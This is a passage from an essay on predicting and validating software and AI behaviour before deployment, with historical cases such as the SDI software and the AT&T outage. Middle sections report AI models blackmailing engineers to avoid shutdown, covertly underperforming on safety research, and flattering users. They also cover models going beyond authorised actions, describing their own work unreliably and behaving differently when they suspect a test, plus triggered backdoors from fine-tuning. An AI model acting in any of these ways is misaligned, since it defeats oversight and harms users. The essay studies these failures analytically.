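In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Security proofs also usually leave out what an attacker can learn from a computer's power consumption. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. A four-page 2007 proof for a new kind of digital signature contained an error, and other researchers broke the system two years later. A proof assistant would probably have caught that error, but Rabin could not have used one to discover Rivest's attack.

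Cryptographers disagree about how much this history weakens the case for proof. Two mathematicians had argued that proofs are often of limited relevance to cryptography, a view Goldreich (2006) called "utterly wrong" in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. Before cryptographers had formal definitions of security, they could trust a system only because clever people had failed to break it. Critics can correct a written definition, and later definitions do account for an attacker who can get messages decrypted. But improving the definitions took years of public attacks, and Dai doubted that there would be as much time with advanced AI.

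When someone objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often than proofs in cryptography, Dai agreed. He suggested that correctness is easier to define for ordinary algorithms, and that testing weeds out many wrong ones before anybody tries to prove them correct. CompCert had both advantages. Dai thought that safety would be even harder to define for advanced AI than for cryptography, and that testing would weed out even fewer mistakes before anybody attempted a proof.

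### Why "safe" is hard to specify

Some requirements are easy to state mathematically, such as that a program never crashes or that it returns the larger of two numbers. Safety is harder to specify for a general AI system, because the system answers questions and takes actions on almost any subject, and whether an answer is safe often depends on facts outside the computer. The same explanation of a poison, for example, may help a doctor or a murderer. A specification that forbids any answer that could contribute to harm would rule out much of medicine and chemistry, and a system could meet it by refusing every request. To write a specification that allows answers whose benefits outweigh their harms, somebody would have to define benefit and harm mathematically and model how people will use the answers.

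One could train another program to predict what people would judge acceptable and use it as the specification. Krentsel and colleagues object that such a program might match every judgement in its training data and still differ from people on new cases, which is the kind of problem that proof was supposed to solve.

MIRI thought that specifying a "friendly" AI would be much harder than specifying a secure or safe computer system because it involves a lot of philosophy. It still argued that an advanced AI system might work if people proved it correct and definitely would not work otherwise. Hoare observed that very large programs worked well although almost nobody had proved them correct, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's claim that an unproven system would definitely not work. But MIRI was thinking of an AI that improves itself, where an early failure might leave nobody able to correct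 it.

Others have been more hopeful about proof, including the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who appealed to it in 1985. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes a strong recent case for it. The paper argues that researchers could extract what a neural network has learned, describe it formally and reason about the description. It also points out that an AI system's calculations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, so engineers could build protections into the networks and machines it would have to use to act.

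This second approach makes the specification much easier to write. For example, engineers might prove that a bank's software never sends more than £10,000 unless an authorised person approves the payment. They could state that rule in a few lines and check it without defining human welfare or understanding the AI. But the proof would not stop the AI from persuading the authorised person to approve the wrong payment.

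## How well do developers predict the behaviour of trained AI models?

Engineers could read the Therac-25's program and find the instructions that were wrong. A trained AI model may contain no such instructions, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. A large language model contains billions of numbers, called *parameters*, that determine how it responds to any text. An automatic training process sets them, and people can't read them as a list of rules.

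OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Its engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers to requests. Each answer receives scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

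Engineers choose the examples and the reward signals, but they don't decide separately how the model will respond to each new request. To predict that, they rely on tests and on an assumption about how the training *generalises*, meaning how it affects behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Many rules can fit the same examples. Suppose every request a model learns to refuse mentions explosives. It may end up refusing dangerous requests in general, or only requests that mention explosives, and its training scores would be the same either way.

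### From conversations to actions

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. It makes test results a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour in use, just as a change in operational profile does for an ordinary program.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models did not carry over well to situations where the models could act. In 2025 Anthropic had put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas where they could act using software tools, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for conversation.

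The researchers also considered whether some other part of the training had taught Claude to misbehave. They rejected this largely because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if this were the cause. Another clue was that adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were no help with the users' requests.

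The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on cases like the test. They collected about 10,000 examples in which Claude resisted a similar temptation, but training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which Claude also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

A developer who saw only those low figures would have been too confident about the models' behaviour in other situations. Training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

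Some broader training carried over better. In one set of examples, Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so Claude itself had no temptation to resist. Training on these examples also reduced misbehaviour in the test to about 1%, with only one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced the best result on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

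Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising, including the small effect of the first 10,000 examples. But they correctly predicted, and gave reasons for expecting, that training on documents about Claude's principles would improve its behaviour. Training on a large set of such documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Most of the experiments used older Claude models, so the same training methods may work differently on newer ones.

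### Insecure code and unexpected malice

In an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in February 2025, training a model on a narrow task changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The set contained 6,000 coding examples whose answers had security flaws and did not mention them. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the model then produced answers saying that AI should enslave humans and recommending violence or fraud to someone who wanted money quickly. It gave answers of this kind to about 20% of a set of neutral questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

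Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. They found that fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had requested it for teaching purposes. The harm apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which a programmer could not have seen by checking the code alone.

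In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave malicious answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. Testers who did not know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that the researchers discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the respondents rated the real ones as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the results. But they are not forecasts, because nobody had to give a probability that could be scored. The question also described the outcome, and judging a described outcome is much easier than thinking of it unprompted.

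The next prediction, that other models would behave the same way, has had mixed results. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London found the effect, at higher rates, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 openly available models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

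Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the 20% figure came from eight questions that the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A prediction that 20% of answers to neutral questions would be malicious would therefore have been wrong for most questions as well as most models.

The misbehaviour appeared late in fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model along the way and looked for the last one that behaved no worse than a model fine-tuned on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. They conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping early. Finding a safe stopping point requires a test for the misbehaviour, so this is useful now that people know about the effect but wouldn't have helped the researchers who first found it.

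Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even without insecure code. *Position* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic and scatological preferences, about 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another study that used misaligned code. The studies differ in more than their training data, so these figures can't show that harmless data is just as bad, but they suggest that almost any odd, narrow training can have some effect. This is why Schreiber and Goldstein counted only misbehaviour beyond that of a model fine-tuned on secure code.

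Researchers have since become better at predicting the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before the narrow fine-tuning, and used the recordings to predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that researchers should study the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data, not as if the model had a malicious personality. That may well lead to better forecasts, though so far researchers are forecasting a kind of failure they already know about.

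### The flattering update

The insecure-code models were experiments, but in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that hundreds of millions of people could use. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The unexpected behaviour seems to have come from combining the changes, as with the modules Parnas described.

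The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. That trial avoided the usual problem of artificial test cases, but it measured approval, which flattery tends to increase.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it, a decision it later called wrong. No test used to approve releases measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company's published specification for its models had a section requiring them to avoid it, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

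OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fault was corrected much faster than most faults in Horizon, partly because millions of people could see the flattery and OpenAI could replace the model centrally. But the company could not take back any bad advice people had already followed. It has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if the measurements looked good.

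### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

OpenAI had no such visible sign with GPT-6 Astra, because the model's behaviour looked like ordinary difficulty with a task. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI first learned of the problem on 20 August 2026, when staff doing safety research complained that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

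OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. The names, comments and documentation presented one task in each pair as safety research and the other as research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so researchers relying on their experience with it would have expected none from Astra.

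Open refusals explain only a small part of the gap, which fell from 6 percentage points to 5 when OpenAI left them out. It fell to 4.7 points when OpenAI also left out cases where Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help, and to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Such doubts were therefore associated with poor work, though this does not prove that they caused it.

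OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, and some of the tasks were ones a cautious model might reasonably refuse, such as training another model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that did not appear in Astra's written reasoning.

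OpenAI has not established what caused the gap, even with full access to the training process. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one automatic grader had rated answers that quietly withheld help above those that refused openly or did the whole job. When the company subtracted the effect of one set of fine-tuning examples from Astra's parameters, the gap disappeared, but training on those examples did not fully explain the behaviour. Reproducing the Therac-25's malfunction revealed what triggered it, but OpenAI's researchers can reproduce the gap without knowing which part of the training produced it.

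Some people had foreseen this general kind of failure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, recalls in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Redwood Research had looked for signs that models might sabotage safety work when that concern could seem paranoid. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour. In everyday use at the company, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, because the model often worked badly without recording a decision to do so.

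Tests sometimes catch a problem before release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI dropped the public release of a later version, planned for October 2026, after internal tests found that the model described its own work less reliably and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The public probably hears about fewer such successes than about models released with problems. But OpenAI had not predicted the result when it planned the launch, and afterwards it had to investigate why the model had become worse.

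### When a model suspects a test

All these tests are less informative if a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently as a result. There are similar cases in ordinary software. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Programmers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a trained model may acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

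Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but never when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, its developers should expect

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

failure, although 1,000 real situations would produce about ten. As with the till and its gift cards, more tests of the same kind would not help. Suspicion is harmless to the estimate if the model is just as suspicious in real use, or if suspicion doesn't affect what it does.

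The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure does not show how that thought affected the model's behaviour.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for not answering that second question. In 43% of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judging model concluded from records of the audited model's internal activity that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema could find little information on whether these choices made Mythos 5.2 look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information,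 a reader can't tell how to adjust the other results.

A model that recognises it is being tested might behave especially well in a test of honesty, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its models sometimes changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, and that they might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed.

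It can also be hard to tell whether safety training has worked. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take hidden actions against its instructions. In Apollo's tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training may have made the model more trustworthy, but Apollo warns that part of the drop could be because the model got better at recognising when it was being tested.

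One response is to make tests look more like real use. Anthropic has built some tests from records of real work inside the company and given the model realistic computer systems to work with. This should help, but the company admits that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it can't be sure how realistic the tests seem to the model. People can also notice failures in ordinary work, as OpenAI's staff did with Astra, which avoids much of this problem but happens too late to prevent the first harm.

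### Right once and right every time

Even when a model does not detect that it is being tested, one good answer can be a poor guide to how it will answer the same question again. A shop till normally shows the same total whenever someone scans the same basket, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester who asks a question once sees only one of the possible answers.

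*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. When success had to be consistent across repeated tries and variants, the average was 85.8%.

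Part of this drop is what one would expect from simple probability. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right only

0.97^4 ≈ 89%

of the time. The models had the ability, since each of the five best could solve at least one attempt in every group, but they didn't use it every time. For the weakest model, the gap between occasional and consistent success was 80 percentage points.

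The exam can't be used to estimate how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because its makers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four tries. They chose those models in May and June 2026. In November, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reported that leading models had made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved seeing something in a picture, so the kind of error was fairly predictable.

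### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model that answers a billion requests may do something its developers never saw in a few thousand tests. Jones and colleagues offer a way to estimate that risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each request, they estimate the chance of a bad answer, which they call the request's *elicitation probability*, rather than only recording whether a bad answer occurred. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular answer even if they would be unlikely to see it in testing.

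They then study how the largest of these probabilities grows as they examine more requests. Suppose the riskiest of 10 requests has a one in 10 million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, the riskiest of 100 has a one in a million chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of a million requests will have a chance of about one in 100. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no weapon instructions.

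The method uses the statistics of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, and a scale on which no forecast can exceed 100%. In the experiments, it could predict how often several kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur across up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had examined.

The forecast still depends on the sample of requests. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will often resemble future ones, and suggest sampling from earlier use or from a small trial. They also propose repeating the calculation after release, so that developers notice if the highest probability starts rising faster than expected. But someone must first name the behaviour to look for. If somebody had thought to ask whether OpenAI's updated GPT-4o would encourage a dangerous decision, the method could have helped the company estimate how often it would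 do so.

### Waymo's average and a closed road

Driverless cars provide a much longer record of trained models at work in the physical world. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that a car's rate is lower, the 3/r rule gives

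3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Waymo calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to a November 2026 article in *Fortune*, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so this distance gives much stronger evidence about injuries. The question about deaths remains open, because the 275 million miles needed to settle it must include no deaths, and Waymo has changed its software along the way. The injury comparison is also Waymo's own. Even so, the difference is large, and a company that expected its cars to injure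 fewer people than human drivers would have been right.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

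Engineers knew that roads close for construction, but the cars' low average injury rate did not mean that they had foreseen what the cars would do at this closure. If such closures accounted for one mile in 100,000, they would make up only 2,700 of the 270 million miles, and the cars could handle every closure badly without much effect on the overall injury rate. Most human drivers would have stopped for the patrol cars, even though human drivers injure more people overall. A comparison of averages can't reveal such a difference, and these incidents would not have appeared in the injury figures because nobody was hurt.

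## How has the record been used to argue that some systems cannot be validated before use?

Waymo learned how its cars behaved at a closed freeway by running them on public roads, and it could then take them off freeways. Learning this way works only if people can still correct the system after its first serious failure. In 1985 computer scientists argued publicly about a missile-defence system that they might have no chance to correct after such a failure, and others have since made a similar argument about advanced AI.

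### Parnas's case against the missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars, officials planned a network of satellites and weapons to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The software would have to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and work out which shots had hit. The estimate in an official study was about 10 million instructions. Reginald Adams's *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990) reports that some analysts later put the figure above 40 million.

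Parnas was one of nine scientists whom the SDI office paid $1,000 a day to advise it on this software. He resigned on 28 June 1985, after the panel's first meeting. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that Parnas was still a consultant to the Navy and did not object to weapons development in general.

In the essays he sent with his resignation, Parnas argued that programmers would have to build assumptions about the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys into the software that recognised them. The Soviet Union could keep those characteristics secret, or change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could know in advance which computers, sensors and communication links would survive, either. Engineers had made software that kept working when some of its parts failed, but only where failures were rare, independent and familiar.

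A realistic trial of the missile defense software was impossible because it would have required a nuclear attack. Programmers of military aircraft software tested even minor changes on the ground and then in flights that closely imitated battle, and faults still appeared in combat. They could correct those faults because wars lasted long enough. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such corrections, and that a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

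These reasons rested on Parnas's general view of programming as a craft of trial and error. He wrote that companies release a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy the managers, not when they know it is correct. He had also spent years rebuilding a Navy program using the best methods academics could recommend. The methods reduced errors, but they worked well only for people who had already built something similar, and nobody had built anything like SDI.

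Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to help. The proved programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, and nobody had a trustworthy specification for SDI. Much longer programs have been proved since 1985, but a proof of any length would still need such a specification.

### McCarthy's reply

The AI pioneer John McCarthy answered the critics in *Computing for SDI*, which he drafted in July 1985. He argued that no law of computer science prevents people from making a program reliable without testing it in war. He thought it was too early to call the software impossible, because nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons that would determine what it had to do. Engineers could test it in simulations more demanding than a real attack and prove parts of it correct. He also argued that the defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack, and that Soviet decoys would themselves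 depend on software that was hard to debug.

McCarthy also cited AT&T's introduction of electronic switching to the American telephone network. He wrote that its program was about as long as the one planned for SDI and more complex, and that it worked when the company turned it on, even though nobody had tested it from end to end.

Parnas replied that McCarthy had misunderstood him (Neumann, 1985, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*). He said he had never claimed that such a program could not be written and debugged, only that nobody could know it was free of serious faults or that its specification was right. McCarthy's point about the laws of computer science doesn't answer this, because a program can be reliable without anyone having good grounds to believe it. But Parnas did not always keep to this weaker claim. He introduced his essays, published later that year, as an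 explanation of why many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built".

Simulation is a better answer to the weaker claim, because it could provide grounds for confidence. The SDI office relied on it too. Commander James Offutt told Mohr that current programming techniques would probably not produce reliable software, but that he was convinced simulation would make realistic testing possible. A simulation can be harsher than a real war in one respect, by including far more missiles than the enemy owns, but it can't include a kind of decoy that nobody on the American side has imagined. If the people who write the simulation rely on the same intelligence reports as those who write the defence software, both programs may contain the same mistake, and the tests won't reveal it.

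Martin Moore, a software analyst, gave a more direct counterexample to Parnas's rule in Neumann's forum. He had written most of the central software for a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys missiles that go off course and threaten populated areas. Engineers could not fully test the system without deliberately blowing up a missile, but he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. His example shows that the rule has exceptions. It is weaker evidence about SDI, because the Cape Canaveral engineers knew exactly which missile they might have to destroy, and that missile was not designed to deceive them.

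Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel that August, reported in the same forum that its members accepted Parnas's assessment of the original design and were looking for an easier one. One suggestion was to put the software into orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watch how it performed, but this would not have tested how it behaved in battle. Horning warned the panel that each tenfold increase in a program's size brings a new set of problems, so success with a million lines would not guarantee success with ten million. He would not call the project impossible, but he expected its builders to sacrifice reliability first, because unreliability is less noticeable than other shortcomings before a system goes into use.

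### Could independent parts make the system testable?

Richard Lipton, the critic of program proofs, stayed on the panel and proposed a design with no central management system. Each satellite would carry its own sensors, weapons and computer, and act alone. Different companies could write the software, and engineers could test each satellite separately. He argued for this design in a debate with Parnas at Stanford in December 1985, according to an attendee's account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985).

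Parnas replied that the satellites would still form one system, whatever anyone called it, because the job was so hard that they would need to share information. He made a related objection to defending in several layers, each of which shoots at the warheads that got past the one before. Suppose there are three layers and each stops 90% of the warheads that reach it. If 9,000 warheads are on their way, roughly the size of the Soviet arsenal at the time, the number that get through is

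9,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that all three layers share a fault that makes them useless against this attack. The average number of warheads that get through rises to

0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 9,000 ≈ 99.

Testing each layer alone would not reveal how likely such a shared fault was. Knight and Leveson published their experiment on separately written programs the following year, and its results supported Parnas's suspicion that failures would not be independent.

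### How good did the defence have to be?

Much of the dispute depended on what people thought the system was for. Adams traces part of the confusion to Reagan's speech. Parnas took the president at his word and judged the software by whether it would let the country stop relying on nuclear weapons. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, thought any progress towards missile defence would be a major achievement. By 1987 the SDI office was saying that the purpose of its first stage was to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed.

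McCarthy's point about deterrence is strong if that was the aim. A defence with a 50% chance of working might well make an attacker hesitate. If the defence failed, the United States would be no worse protected than before, provided it had kept its own missiles. Parnas argued at Stanford that having to keep them defeated the original purpose. The Americans would act as if the defence did not exist because they couldn't trust it, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that it worked, and might respond by building more missiles.

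The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reached a conclusion close to Parnas's. Its report *SDI* (1988) judged that there was a significant probability of "catastrophic failure" in the system's first real battle, meaning a loss of at least 90% of its performance. The report gave no figure for that probability, saying only that it was large enough to take seriously. The SDI office replied that the military had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without testing either completely.

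Parnas sat on the agency's advisory panel, so its report was not an entirely independent check on his views, although the panel also included defence contractors. The agency did have some evidence that testing before a war could reveal mistaken assumptions, at least about faults in the defence's own equipment. Engineers who tested a prototype of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, found that they had designed it to tolerate the wrong set of faults. They corrected this within a few weeks by changing perhaps 10% of the code.

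The United States never built the system that Reagan described, so no battle ever settled the argument.

### What happened to the telephone network

People disputed McCarthy's telephone example well before AT&T's network collapsed. In the Arms-Discussion Digest, Barry Shein of Boston University cited a friend who had developed software for the telephone company in the 1970s and had many stories of its failures. She had told him that the network seemed reliable partly because callers who were cut off redialled without knowing that 25,000 other calls had been cut off too. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto replied that the worldwide telephone system was more complex than SDI might ever be, though he did not claim that the experience would apply to SDI. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification,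 which is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's account of a program that worked when AT&T turned it on.

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, a switch in New York, one of the large computers that route long-distance calls, had a minor hardware problem. It stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, which was routine. According to AT&T (1990), when the New York switch began sending calls again, the processors in neighbouring switches updated their records to show it was back in service. A software fault left each processor vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other in that time, they damaged the processor's data and it had to restart. A second processor took over, but another closely spaced pair of calls could disable that one too.

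Each switch that went down could bring down its own neighbours when it recovered and began sending its backlog of calls. The failures spread repeatedly through the network's 114 switches and blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*. The paper traces the fault to one misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave a block of code early. Traffic that day was lighter than on a normal Monday.

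The 1990 collapse is not evidence against McCarthy's claim that the original program worked when AT&T turned it on, because the faulty code did not exist when he was writing. AT&T's director of technology development confirmed in Neumann (1990), *Cause of AT&T network failure*, that the company had loaded the code into all 114 switches in mid-December 1989. The switches were a model called the 4ESS, to which the *Bell System Technical Journal* (1977) had devoted an issue, so McCarthy may have had an earlier version of their software in mind, though he did not name the model.

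The collapse does affect what people can conclude from such a success, because it shows that engineers can make software less reliable by correcting it in use. Parnas was right that they also make software reliable this way. The network had worked well for years, and AT&T had rigorously tested the new code in its laboratories and run it for a month. The update was meant to make the network more robust by letting switches reach a backup signalling network faster.

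AT&T's engineers stopped the collapse before they understood the fault. They stabilised the network that evening by suspending traffic on the backup links, which reduced the load on the failing processors. On Tuesday they went back to the previous version of the program, and after that they found the fault and reproduced it in a laboratory. If a missile defence failed and took nine hours to recover, as the network did, the war would be over before it worked again.

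The telephone network's longer record is much better than its 1990 collapse suggests. Kuhn (1997) was surprised to find that software errors accounted for only 2% of the downtime in the US public telephone network, less than any other cause except vandalism. His data came from 1992 to 1994, so they leave out the collapse. The data show how reliable a very large program can become when people have years to correct it, a point both Parnas and McCarthy could have accepted.

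### The 2012 debate about AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a similar argument to AI in May 2012 when explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. The institute expected that somebody would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, and it wanted to work out in advance how to give such a system goals compatible with human welfare.

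In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had succeeded by its own standards, having designed an AI, written a formal argument that the AI's goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute then switched the AI on and let it reshape the world. The programmers might have expressed their values wrongly, or expressed them correctly without foreseeing where they would lead. The AI might also have a mistaken picture of the world that caused no trouble until the AI had already changed a great deal. Karnofsky cited Wei Dai's worry about provable security, but said his main reason was an intuition that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops.

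Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, challenged it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He agreed that most goals that look sensible at first glance would be fatal, and that a proof would help only if people proved the right thing. But he argued that human values are not infinitely complicated, so the number of traps is finite too. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable people would miss one.

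A finite number of traps can still be too many. Suppose there are 45, and the reviewers have an independent 95% chance of noticing each. The chance that they notice all of them is

0.95^45 ≈ 10%,

which would give Karnofsky his 90% if every missed trap were fatal. With only five traps, the chance of noticing them all would be 77%. Nobody knew the number of traps or how good reviewers would be at finding them, so Yudkowsky was right to question the figure, but he had no better one to offer.

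Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and wrong guesses carried no penalty. He thus accepted much of what Karnofsky had said about feedback, and they disagreed mainly about whether feedback was available. Karnofsky proposed building the AI as a "tool", which would work out a plan and display it without carrying it out. People could examine the plan, adjust the program and try again, automating more of the process only after the tool had proved reliable.

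Yudkowsky doubted that people could examine the plans well enough. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence and said that the resulting protein would cure cancer, its users might have no way to check this. Rewarding the AI for making accurate predictions that users understood would not be enough either. He borrowed a reader's example of a sick person who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the person will certainly die soon, expecting this to drive the person to suicide, and the prediction comes true. User feedback protects people only if the user can recognise a bad answer before acting on it.

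Readers who argued online about the 90% figure cited the record of ordinary software. One asked what share of complex programs surprise their programmers when first run, and guessed close to 100%. Others replied that NASA did much better with the Shuttle, though only after years of corrections and with simulators for testing the software safely. One reader added that even ordinary simulation makes a program much better on its first real run than a program that nobody has ever run.

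The guess of nearly 100% fits the early EDSAC programs but does little to support Karnofsky's 90%. Surprises range from a table printed in the wrong place to a fatal dose of radiation, so we can't get a rate of disasters from a rate of surprises without knowing what share of the surprises are disastrous. The readers also used "first run" to mean both the first time anyone starts a program and the first time anyone relies on it, and a developer can run thousands of tests between the two.

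One reader suggested that AI developers divide a system into parts, test each one, then join two at a time and test again, so that dangerous behaviour might show up in a harmless form before anyone ran the whole system. Others pointed out, as Parnas had about modules, that the difficult step was predicting the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts.

### Later versions of the argument

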